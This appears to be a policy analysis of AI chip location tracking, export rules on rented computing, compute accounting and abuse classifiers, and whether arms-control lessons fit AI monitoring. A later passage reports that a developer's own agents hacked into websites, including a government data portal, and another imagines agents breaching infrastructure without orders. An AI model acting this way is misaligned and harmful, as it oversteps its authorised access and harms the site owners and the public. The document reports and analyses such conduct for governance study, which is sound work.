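Each landmark's measurement defines a circle, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. Alpay and Alpay (2026) tried this in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, using rented chips and a public network of measurement probes. For an Nvidia B200, they received times from 169 probes and discarded one that was physically impossible. The nearest probe recorded 0.79 ms, which put the chip within 79 km of it. Together the probes placed the chip within 44 km of its declared data centre and ruled out all 11 alternative sites. For an older V100, whose nearest probe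 was farther away, the figure was 270 km.

The method became imprecise with fewer landmarks. In a test with 30, the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. For a machine that was supposed to be in Sofia, the measurements ruled out nine other cities but not Reykjavik. These hosts were few and all cooperated, so the results show what is physically possible but provide little evidence about error rates across a whole industry.

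El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* reports an analysis by CSET, a research centre in Washington, which found that even in the best conditions the method could hardly locate a chip more precisely than to within about 20 km. That is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in, but it may not distinguish two data centres in the same region.

The method is cheap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The range assumes 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the same original study but gives a cost of less than $1 million over several years, with several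 dozen servers. Using fewer servers would cost less but, as the Sofia test shows, could leave a chip's location very uncertain. Even $12.5 million a year, spread over 100,000 chips, is only $125 per chip, and each chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

### Identifying the chip without a key

A timed reply is useful only if it comes from the right chip. If a stored key identifies the chip, the check depends on that key staying secret. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by small manufacturing differences instead. Their program makes many parts of a chip race to add one to a shared counter. The order in which the parts reach the counter varies from chip to chip and forms a fingerprint that the manufacturer can record before sale.

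Tee and Happel tested 24 Nvidia H200 chips. One run of the program identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better match of two runs did so every time. This was a harder test than Alpay and Alpay's fingerprinting test, which distinguished two chips of different models. But the sample was small. At the single-run error rate of 1.2%, each round of checks on 100,000 chips would misidentify about 1,200 of them, and telling that many chips apart is probably harder than telling apart 24. Tee and Happel also want to know whether the fingerprints survive transport, ageing and temperature changes.

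Combining the fingerprint with the timing is also a problem because one run takes about 2.9 seconds, nearly 300 times as long as the 10 ms journey in the example. If the running time varied by only 10 ms, the distance estimate would be uncertain by 1,000 km.

### What a location leaves out

A chip's location does not show who is using it, what it is computing or why. A GPU in Malaysia could be used by a local hospital or by a Chinese company renting it over the internet, and its reply to a location check would take the same time in either case.

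Delay-based checks are far less intrusive than a visit. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection and delay-based checks as equally effective, but only inspection as invasive. They based these ratings on their own judgement, not on tests. Still, an inspector who walks through a data centre to count chips also sees its layout and equipment, the kind of exposure that Coe and Vaynman treat as a risk in their model of arms control.

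Anyone who matched chip locations with a register of owners could still count a major developer's chips at each site. A rival could use that count to estimate how large a model the developer could train. Large data centres are hard to hide anyway, so the number and type of chips would probably be more sensitive than the address.

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional service, which the company said would help data-centre operators "maximize uptime". Besides location, the tool collects data on how busy each chip is, its power use, its memory traffic and the performance of its links to other chips (Jacobs, *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*). These data help an operator find faults, but they could also help an outsider guess what the operator is doing, since thousands of linked chips that stay busy together for weeks are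 probably training a large model.

Jacobs thought the tool unlikely to do much against smuggling, because operators could decline it. Within a year, some operators were required to use it. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* described a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that on 30 November Nvidia announced that some overseas AI cloud providers would have to use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. By then the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs.

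A maintenance tool became part of export enforcement without any chips being replaced. Its new purpose is still narrow, since the audits cover only identity and location. But Nvidia already receives data on how busy the chips are, and the Commerce Department would need a new rule or agreement, but no new equipment, to obtain them.

### A chip that reports and a chip that needs permission

Jacobs notes that Fleet Intelligence cannot disable a chip. A location check like this restrains a developer only if someone acts on the result. For example, the government might remove a country from the list of permitted places and then ask Nvidia to stop supplying a company there. The company could keep using the chips it already had while it argued its case or looked for other suppliers.

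Adding the power to disable chips would remove that delay. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that regulators might one day lock chips remotely or slow them down if manufacturers added further mechanisms. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) likewise describes how a regulator could determine a chip's location and then "take policy actions".

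Infobae reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic US congressman, plans a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and make each chip check its licence before connecting. A government could then stop a developer by letting the licence expire, whereas it would have to take further action if the chip only reported its location. A fault in the licensing system could also halt lawful work.

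Much would depend on how long a licence lasts. A developer that falls out of favour may have months to find other chips if licences last a year, but only a day if they last a day. The length could be one setting in the licensing software, so a rival that accepted yearly licences would have to trust the issuer not to shorten them.

The Chip Security Act, a pending bill on location checks for chips, would not ban kill switches. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, claims in *The Chip Security Act* that it "explicitly forbids" them, but the sentence it quotes only rules out interpreting the bill as requiring them. A manufacturer could still add one voluntarily, and a later law could require it.

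### Who is renting the chips

A developer can train a model on chips rented from a cloud provider, even if the chips are in another country, and identity checks are meant to show who the customer really is. Commerce Department rules have covered this kind of remote access since 19 November 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations* explains that an exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that serves countries barred from buying them.

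Avellar and Grunewald, who wrote before these rules took effect, describe a thorough check on a chip buyer. The seller collects the customer's registered name, owners, subsidiaries, directors, computing sites and intended use, then compares the names with official lists of restricted companies and people. An auditor can also ask whether the declared use makes sense for the business. Very heavy computing by a biology laboratory, for instance, might warrant further checks. A cloud provider could run much the same check on its customers.

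They rate the identity check as moderately effective and the comparison with the line of business as weak. These ratings are again judgements, and they include no rate of false alarms. The identity check also takes place before a sale, so it does not show what the customer does afterwards.

The file on a major developer contains its corporate structure, its sites and a statement of its plans. The developer may have published some of this, but probably not the plans. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers pool their records to detect customers who exceed a limit on computing. If they did, the pooled records would show most of the computing that the developer rents across all providers.

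A government could use the identity check to restrict a developer by adding it to a list, without changing the provider's procedure. It could also cap how much certain customers may rent. eTeknix reports, without giving a source, that Nvidia has limited the share of its cards that providers may rent out for Chinese AI development. If that is right, identity checks already support a limit on a whole country's developers, because a provider must know its customers' nationality to apply a national cap.

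Outsiders can see some of these changes. The Commerce Department publishes its list of restricted companies, so a developer would soon learn if it had been added. A private request to a few cloud providers would be much harder to notice, and a customer they turned away might never learn whether the reason was politics, credit or a shortage of chips.

### Counting the computation in a training run

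Training is the stage at which a developer creates a model, and more computation generally produces a more capable one. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers calculate each customer's total from four numbers:

computation = peak speed of a chip × share of that speed in use × time × number of chips.

The unit of computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single step of arithmetic. Suppose that a customer rents 1,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly that of an Nvidia H100. At 40% of that speed, the chips together perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and reach 10²⁴ operations in 29 days.

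The provider knows from its bills how many chips a customer used and for how long. It may not know what share of the chips' peak speed the customer used, and Avellar and Grunewald would let it assume a standard value or estimate the share from the electricity consumed. If the provider assumes 40%, its estimate of total computation will be a third too high when the true share is 30% and a fifth too low when it is 50%. Errors of that size matter mainly for customers close to a legal limit.

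A more serious weakness is that the total includes every kind of computing. A company answering millions of customers' questions with an existing model may use as much as one training a new model. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues treat distinguishing the two as the first task of monitoring chips. They would like tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips to do this, but expect inspectors to need continuing physical access until those exist. Billing records therefore reveal little confidential information but cannot isolate a training run, and the physical access they consider reliable would bring inspectors into the places where a developer keeps its secrets.

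If competitors or a foreign government obtained the twice-yearly reports that Avellar and Grunewald propose, they could tell from even a simple total how fast a developer was expanding and perhaps when to expect its next model.

Parties can widen the monitoring of training compute just by changing a threshold. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Both would have been allowed under a limit of 10²⁵ but banned under one of 10²⁴, and the same records could be used to enforce either limit. Their proposal lets the parties change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect, which is sensible because better methods produce more capable models from the same computation. Its stated aim is to restrain the leading developers.

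A government would be less convincing if it described such measurement as a check on terrorists. Avellar and Grunewald concede that some of the most worrying uses, including the development of weapons of mass destruction, may not need exceptional amounts of computing. If so, a high threshold is better at finding major developers than terrorists. The government could answer that it has to watch the largest runs because they produce the models terrorists would most like to misuse. This may well be true, but a government that wanted to hold back a foreign competitor would give the same answer.

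### Searching for harmful requests

An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can pass every request and reply through a classifier, a program trained to recognise particular kinds of text, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. When the classifier's score exceeds a set level, the company can block the reply, send the exchange to a human reviewer or close the account. It can also compare accounts, because questions that look harmless individually may form a worrying pattern.

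Because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that users seek help with a weapon in 10 of a million conversations in a day, and that the classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Reviewers would receive 9 harmful conversations and about 1,000 innocent ones. The company could reduce false alarms by raising the classifier's threshold, but the classifier would then miss more of the harmful conversations.

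Users often explain what they want, so this tool comes closest of the four to detecting purpose, but it can also reveal the most about a customer. Engineers at a rival company who use the model to write software may give it their source code and describe the problem they are stuck on. A false alarm could lead a reviewer to read that material.

The company can also already cut a user off. It could turn the search against a competitor just by training the classifier to detect a new category, such as chip design or research on training AI models, or by sending the findings to a new recipient. Users would notice if the company blocked replies, but not if it copied their conversations to an intelligence agency.

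This matters less to a major developer than it might seem, because a developer that runs its own model on its own computers sends nothing to anyone else's classifier. The same is true of anyone who runs a publicly downloadable model on their own computers. Abuse detection could keep a major developer from using a competitor's model, but not from training its own.

### Designs that would expose or prevent a change

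How easily these tools can be distinguished depends largely on where a change happens. A customer can inspect software on its own machines but cannot see what the monitoring organisation does on its servers.

| Safeguard | What it would expose or prevent | What could still change |
|---|---|---|
| Open code on the customer's machines | Collection of new kinds of data | Who receives the data later |
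| Data that stay with the customer | New uses of old records | The rule the customer must meet |
| No disabling function | Remote shutdown | A later update could add one |
| Shared control of updates | Any change that one party opposes | Changes that all the controlling parties want |

Fleet Intelligence has the first safeguard and, for now, the third. TecnoAndroid reports that the Fleet Intelligence program on the customer's servers is open source and can only read data, but that it sends the data to a cloud service run by Nvidia. A customer could therefore discover that the program had started to collect something new, but not that Nvidia had begun to share records it already held. Nvidia has not explained how it will verify locations during audits, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it has disclosed no enforcement procedures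 or penalties.

Keeping data with the customer would help more. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a secure device that contacts a landmark, possibly without identifying itself, and works out its position. The device then verifiably states that it is in a permitted area, without revealing anything more precise. There would be no central record of locations for an agency to request later.

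Secure hardware that lets a chip prove it is in Malaysia, for example, without revealing its exact location could also be used to control what the chip does. With different instructions, the same chip could block a training run above a certain size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a strong enough version would make location checks unnecessary, because "governance could be conducted remotely". A developer that accepted the hardware to protect its privacy would also have accepted most of the equipment needed to control its use of the chips.

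Control of the instructions is therefore at least as important as their initial content. A manufacturer could build chips that accept new monitoring software only with two digital signatures, its own and one from a body that represents the customers or their governments. The second signatory's role would resemble Europol's in the SWIFT agreement, except that it would approve software changes instead of data requests. Requiring two signatures would slow urgent security repairs, and either signatory could delay an update for unrelated political reasons.

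Independent measurement is easier to arrange. When Nvidia's location feature was new, TRT World reported that it timed replies to Nvidia's own servers, so a customer had to trust Nvidia for both the chip and the timing. Alpay and Alpay used public probes and recorded each measurement's ID number, so anyone can retrieve the data and repeat the calculation. Two rival governments could each run landmarks and compare results. This would protect a developer from a false accusation, but not from a change in the list of permitted countries.

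Some checks avoid the problem of updates because they involve almost no software. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that officials pick a chip at random by its serial number and ask the owner to send it to a nearby American embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours, where officials would check it and return it. In one set of 1,056 GPUs that they cite, operators already replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults, so occasional requests would add little work. The method needs a register of owners, trained staff and secure storage, and it samples only a few chips at a time. But the check would not show what a chip has been computing, and officials could not extend it to do so without asking the owner for something visibly different.

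## Reactions to AI monitoring by governments and developers

American officials and legislators present chip tracking as a way to stop smuggling. The researcher Erich Grunewald told Transformer that smugglers usually use a shell company in Malaysia or another third country, which imports the chips legally, relabels them, sends them on to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. In 2025 the Financial Times found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had reached China within three months, after a brief stop in Southeast Asian ports.

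### Tracking chips to stop smuggling

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a companion bill in the House. The bill would make chipmakers track advanced AI chips and tell the government if they suspect that any have reached prohibited users, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Infobae reports that the permitted tracking methods include site inspections, sworn statements from companies, and chips that signal their position when they connect. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan also backed location checks, to ensure that chips "are not in countries of concern".

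China's cybersecurity regulator asked Nvidia whether such features could serve as backdoors, giving the United States hidden access to secure systems. Nvidia firmly denied it, TRT World reported. The company also said publicly that its chips contained no "kill switches" and that adding them would be a bad idea. The bill required neither, because a timed location check works without a backdoor or a kill switch, as Transformer pointed out.

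The regulator's question is weak evidence of what Beijing believed, because China is trying to depend less on foreign chips and doubts about Nvidia's security help Chinese manufacturers. But the question was reasonable, since Bill Foster, a sponsor of the House bill, plans to propose an operating licence that would give Washington something close to the switch that Nvidia disowned.

The chip industry objected mainly to the cost and difficulty of tracking. In July 2025 its trade bodies, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the requirements "burdensome" and asked for a feasibility study before any legislation. In March 2026 the association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill, calling its requirements new, untested and possibly unworkable. Critics also said that major chip redesigns take two or three years, while the bill allowed 180 days. James Petrie of the Future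 of Life Institute, an AI risk group, replied that Nvidia's documents showed the necessary key was already in the chips.

Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately that of course they could comply. They put nothing in writing, Nvidia has not confirmed the conversation, and Foster wants the bill to pass. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool is better evidence. It became generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid, two months after the association called tracking untested. Still, a tool that works for willing customers may not work against smugglers who try to defeat it.

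The industry's commercial argument was stronger. If foreign buyers distrust tracked chips, some may turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, although Huawei's chips are still well behind. Nvidia could lose those customers even if their suspicions were mistaken.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for some overseas cloud providers. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes the company's declared aim, "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion". Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery, CBS News reported, but gave no date for the tracking requirement to begin.

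In early October, Nvidia had called the diversion of controlled chips insignificant compared with the capacity China already had. By the end of November, it was imposing a new obligation on its customers to address diversion. Congressional committees were about to question its chief executive on export controls, so political pressure probably explains the change better than any new estimate of smuggling.

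The Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism for tracking the location or monitoring the inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad, was close to becoming law by then. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill. His was the last approval the negotiators needed, according to people familiar with the talks. Congress had not yet published or voted on the final bill, and the administration could still seek changes, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

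The same package contains the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. If both measures pass, a single law will create the tracking duty and strengthen the ban that tracking helps to enforce.

### The rule on rented computing

A location check cannot show who is renting a chip. As the United States tightened its controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that data centres there could sell computing time to Chinese companies barred from buying the chips, apparently within the law.

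In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued a rule to stop this. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gave the aim as preventing companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The rule itself, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is blunter. It says the restrictions "will undermine the ability of companies headquartered in countries of concern" to train advanced AI models on American chips. (Both documents call AI "Super Intelligence", as a presidential order requires.)

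The text justifies the rule on the grounds that such models might help a government to develop weapons of mass destruction, spy through computer networks or spread disinformation. The rule applies to a company, even one not suspected of any of these, if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

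The licence requirement applies when exporters know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give such companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that the threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. At 40% of their peak speed, 750 H100s would take about 39 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, and about five months to match the computation that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate for DeepSeek-R1.

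The threshold therefore affects companies much smaller than the largest developers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls it "notably low". The earlier AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that a website shows its users. This suggests the department is not trying to deny Chinese companies every use of American chips. But the exemption covers only systems built and used exclusively for that purpose, and it excludes anything that generates new content. If a Chinese company wanted to rent enough chips to train a medical model, for instance, its provider would have to apply for a licence, which the bureau would consider case by case.

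The rule and Nvidia's tracking requirement affect different people.

| | Nvidia's tracking requirement | Remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Declared aim | Combat smuggling and diversion | Stop circumvention and hinder the training of advanced models by companies from countries of concern |
| Who must act | Some AI cloud providers outside the US | Chip exporters and data centres, including foreign ones |
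| What they must establish | Which chips they hold, and where | Who uses the computing power, and who owns the user |
| What a Chinese company could lose | Chips that someone diverted illegally | Computing power that it could previously rent openly |

The rule also turns a check before sale into continuing surveillance of customers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), if a data centre starts by serving permitted customers and later rents enough computing power to Chinese ones, the change requires a licence, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. WilmerHale adds that exporters may have to look into their customers' customers. If a foreign data centre will not or cannot supply enough information, the bureau presumes the exporter knows of a violation.

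Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold had 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. The department also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion. Shortly before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister had said that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. American pressure may have encouraged this requirement, but Malaysia also has its own reasons to know how much electricity the industry uses.

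### Did the purpose widen?

The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the rule as "a logical extension of existing controls", and this description has some merit. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) notes that since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies, even outside China. A company that cannot buy these chips but can rent them still gets most of the benefit. If the goal was always to limit Chinese access to advanced computing, the bureau has only closed a gap.

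But the bureau itself had told companies that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over such services. Congress has not passed the bill, and WilmerHale questions whether the bureau has the power to impose every part of the new rule.

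The bureau now says that its 2023 restrictions already covered renting computing power to Chinese companies. The National Law Review is sceptical because the earlier rule did not expressly cover such rentals. If the bureau is right, a provider that relied on the usual reading of its advice may have been breaking the law for three years. A major developer would be sensible to ask whether officials might later reinterpret the limits on their use of monitoring data in the same way.

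So the range of conduct the controls cover has widened much more than their underlying goal. The term "smuggling" describes one way of evading the controls but leaves out why the United States wants to keep the chips from China. The tracking tool serves that larger purpose even if Nvidia uses it only to find smuggled chips.

The United States has also loosened some controls on chip exports. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China with case-by-case review. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the Bureau had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. The November rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required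 licences worldwide but which the government never enforced.

By mid-November, however, Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed H200s to China. Within a year, Chinese buyers had seen legal purchases become a possibility and then grow less likely. The same location check could enforce either the stricter policy or the looser one, so buyers could not have learned which to expect by inspecting the technology.

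On 17 November, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the remote-access rule "a typical act of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said that Washington "keeps overstretching the concept of national security", according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. He said the rule contradicted understandings between the two governments, without specifying which, and promised "necessary measures". Six days later, when a reporter asked about American chip sales, he said China had already made its position clear (Global Times).

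Washington and Beijing largely agree about what the rule is meant to do. According to its text, the rule will hinder Chinese companies that want to train advanced models, and Guo said it "unreasonably suppresses" China's high-tech industries. They disagree about the motive and about whether American security justifies the rule. The Chinese government could read in the rule itself that Chinese companies were a target, whereas in the dispute over missile defence Russia and China had to infer that a system declared to be against North Korea was really aimed at them.

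Chen Hong, an academic in Shanghai, told Global Times that the rule's exemptions for American companies showed a wish to protect American business as well. His criticism fits one part of the rule, which now requires a licence for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil unless the recipient or its parent company is headquartered in the United States. But regulators may find American companies easier to supervise, and those companies' suppliers have to file monthly reports. The limit on renting to Chinese companies has no exception for American-run data centres.

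Chip tracking is therefore an imperfect test of whether rivals believe a scope statement. Smugglers are a third party, but they matter because they supply the rival. The controls behind chip tracking have always applied to Chinese companies by name or nationality, much as China was the declared target of the Sentinel missile defence of 1967. Beijing's objections show how a rival reacts when it knows it is the target, but not how it would react to monitoring that really exempted it.

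### The US-China incident channel

A channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 comes closer to such a case. At a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, reported in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (The Straits Times). They also agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and the White House described the outcome in similar terms. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) adds that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, so the channel rested on a political commitment.

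The declared purpose of the US-China AI dialogue applies to both countries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that it should protect both from the risks of AI, prevent misunderstandings, and allow either side to warn the other promptly of a serious incident. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) also quotes him as expecting the two governments to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

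In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagined AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure without orders from their government. He wrote that it was unclear how one government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. A warning that a company had lost control of its agents might prevent retaliation, if the recipient believed it. A government that had ordered the attack could send the same warning, so it would be more credible if it included technical records that were hard to fake.

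By mid-November the two governments had established the dialogue and were setting up the channel, according to Bessent, but important details of the channel were still missing. On 17 November, the day before Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether the text would define an incident. A stolen model, a computer intrusion and a market crash might all qualify.

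China's acceptance of the channel in principle fits the idea that rivals object less to a system that treats them equally. However, the channel also requires very little of either government. Each decides what to report, so it can keep its developers' secrets, and neither gains a right to inspect anything. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, the channel exposes little because it detects little. It would be a harder test if one government had to warn the other about an embarrassing failure at its own leading developer, particularly if the warning might reveal a weakness the other could exploit.

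The timing also linked the channel to the chip dispute. Less than a week after news of Bessent's speech, BIS issued the remote-access rule, which it said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed. A Chinese official deciding how much to reveal through the channel would notice that the Treasury was involved in both the channel and the rule. Bessent may have seen no contradiction, since a government can share warnings about accidents while limiting a competitor's access to chips.

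### Scrutiny of the companies

Chip tracking and identity checks are used to detect prohibited customers. The incidents of 2026 drew attention to the developers themselves, after OpenAI acknowledged that its own agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. A classifier that screens customers' requests for harmful uses could miss this kind of failure, because it can happen without any customer asking for anything harmful. Detecting it requires monitoring the company's own agents.

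Some American legislators want to make part of that monitoring compulsory. According to Lau and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan's draft revision of the FRONTIER Act would expand the reporting of safety incidents and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by the start of December. The draft would override only less strict state AI laws, so developers could still face tougher rules in some states.

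The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants to go further and let the government halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk. Like an operating licence for chips, this would give the government direct power over developers. A new cross-party group in the House plans a lighter approach. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, its members would use their contacts in industry, government and intelligence to find out what happened and inform Congress.

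No one could credibly claim that these proposals would leave major developers alone, because they target what those companies do. A declaration of purpose would have to give developers a narrower assurance, for instance that auditors would use what they saw only to judge safety.

Nvidia, which supplies the developers, has accepted some outside checks but resisted other controls. It is cooperating with the Commerce Department's audits of chip locations and supports legislation to give the remote-access rule a firmer legal basis, though in July it had warned that limits on remote access could have "a material impact on our business". In 2025 it led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, against the Gain AI Act, which would have given American companies priority over buyers in China for AI chips.

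The location audits apply mainly to Nvidia's customers, while the Gain AI Act would have restricted Nvidia's own sales, so Nvidia had less to lose from the audits. An AI developer would find an audit harder to accept, because the auditors would examine the developer's own research. Under Trahan's draft, they would look at how far AI systems had taken over building new models, which a competitor or rival government would also very much like to know. The exchange that Bessent expects between Washington and Beijing would reveal much less if the two governments shared only their testing methods and not the results for each model.

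## Whether lessons from nuclear arms control apply to AI monitoring

The history of missile defence suggests that an AI monitoring system meant for weak actors, such as smugglers or terrorists, can also affect strong ones. Strong rivals plan for what a system could do, whatever its owner says it is for, so declaring a limited purpose will not be enough to reassure them.

Most AI monitoring affects strong actors as well as weak ones; searches for harmful requests are the exception. An outsider can't tell which of a thousand clusters of chips belongs to a terrorist, so a monitor has to look at all of them, including the largest, which belong to major developers. But monitoring can affect a rival without threatening it. Losing commercial secrets would endanger stability in the nuclear sense only if states thought falling behind in AI was about as dangerous as losing their deterrent.

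Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task, might develop new weapons fast enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. They add that Russia "would not take solace in American assurances" of peaceful use. Karl Mueller, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues more generally that when a government's words and actions conflict, foreign audiences will usually go by the actions.

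The evidence from AI is mixed. China's question about backdoors in Nvidia's chips is what one would expect from a rival that judges a system by what it can do rather than by its declared purpose. But Beijing could have believed the declared purpose of the remote-access rule and still objected to it.

The argument also assumes that the rival gains nothing from the system. That is roughly true of missile defence, since China gains little when the United States protects itself from North Korea. But China might gain much more if monitoring stopped a terrorist from using AI to design a pathogen, so it might tolerate a monitoring system it did not fully trust.

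### Monitoring for terrorists and for sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls on the major powers to act on their common interest in keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They cite the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons after the Cold War. Washington and Moscow had been enemies for forty years, but neither wanted a terrorist to get a warhead.

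"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that the major powers will deter one another by threatening sabotage, an arrangement it calls mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). A state that saw a rival making a bid for sole control of superintelligence would disrupt the project, probably with cyberattacks at first and in the extreme case with missile strikes on data centres. Each side would know this and hold back from such a bid. The clearest trigger for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM states threaten to stop a project before it succeeds rather than to retaliate after an attack.

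The threat of sabotage works only if data centres remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues draw a parallel with the ABM Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union left most of their territory undefended against ballistic missiles, and suggest that rivals agree not to harden their data centres against sabotage. They also propose chips that report their location and can be disabled remotely, and inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary computing.

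Much of the information that helps to catch a smuggler would also help a saboteur. With a register of every advanced chip, an export official could check whether 1,000 chips sold to a Malaysian company are still in Malaysia, and a military planner could find the address where a rival has linked 100,000 chips together. A government that adopted the whole strategy could not honestly say that it tracked chips only to stop smuggling.

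A developer might still prefer to be in the register, because a rival that can confirm a data centre is used only to answer customers' questions has no reason to attack it. Sparing such centres is one of the declared aims of the inspections, whereas American interceptors offer China no comparable protection.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates how likely this kind of deterrence is to slow AI development, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He thinks it 70% likely that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he sees a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American development by at least six months and, if it did, a 60% chance that Washington would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25%.

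The figures are one analyst's guesses, and the first depends on how Beijing sees AI. Delaney has the impression that influential people in China are more doubtful than Americans about whether today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If he is right, they have less reason to fear an American monopoly and may see chip tracking mainly as a trade restriction. But his account is second-hand, whereas Zhao's account of missile defence drew on close knowledge of Chinese experts. The others in this debate also write about Beijing from outside China.

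### Whether rivals can see enough

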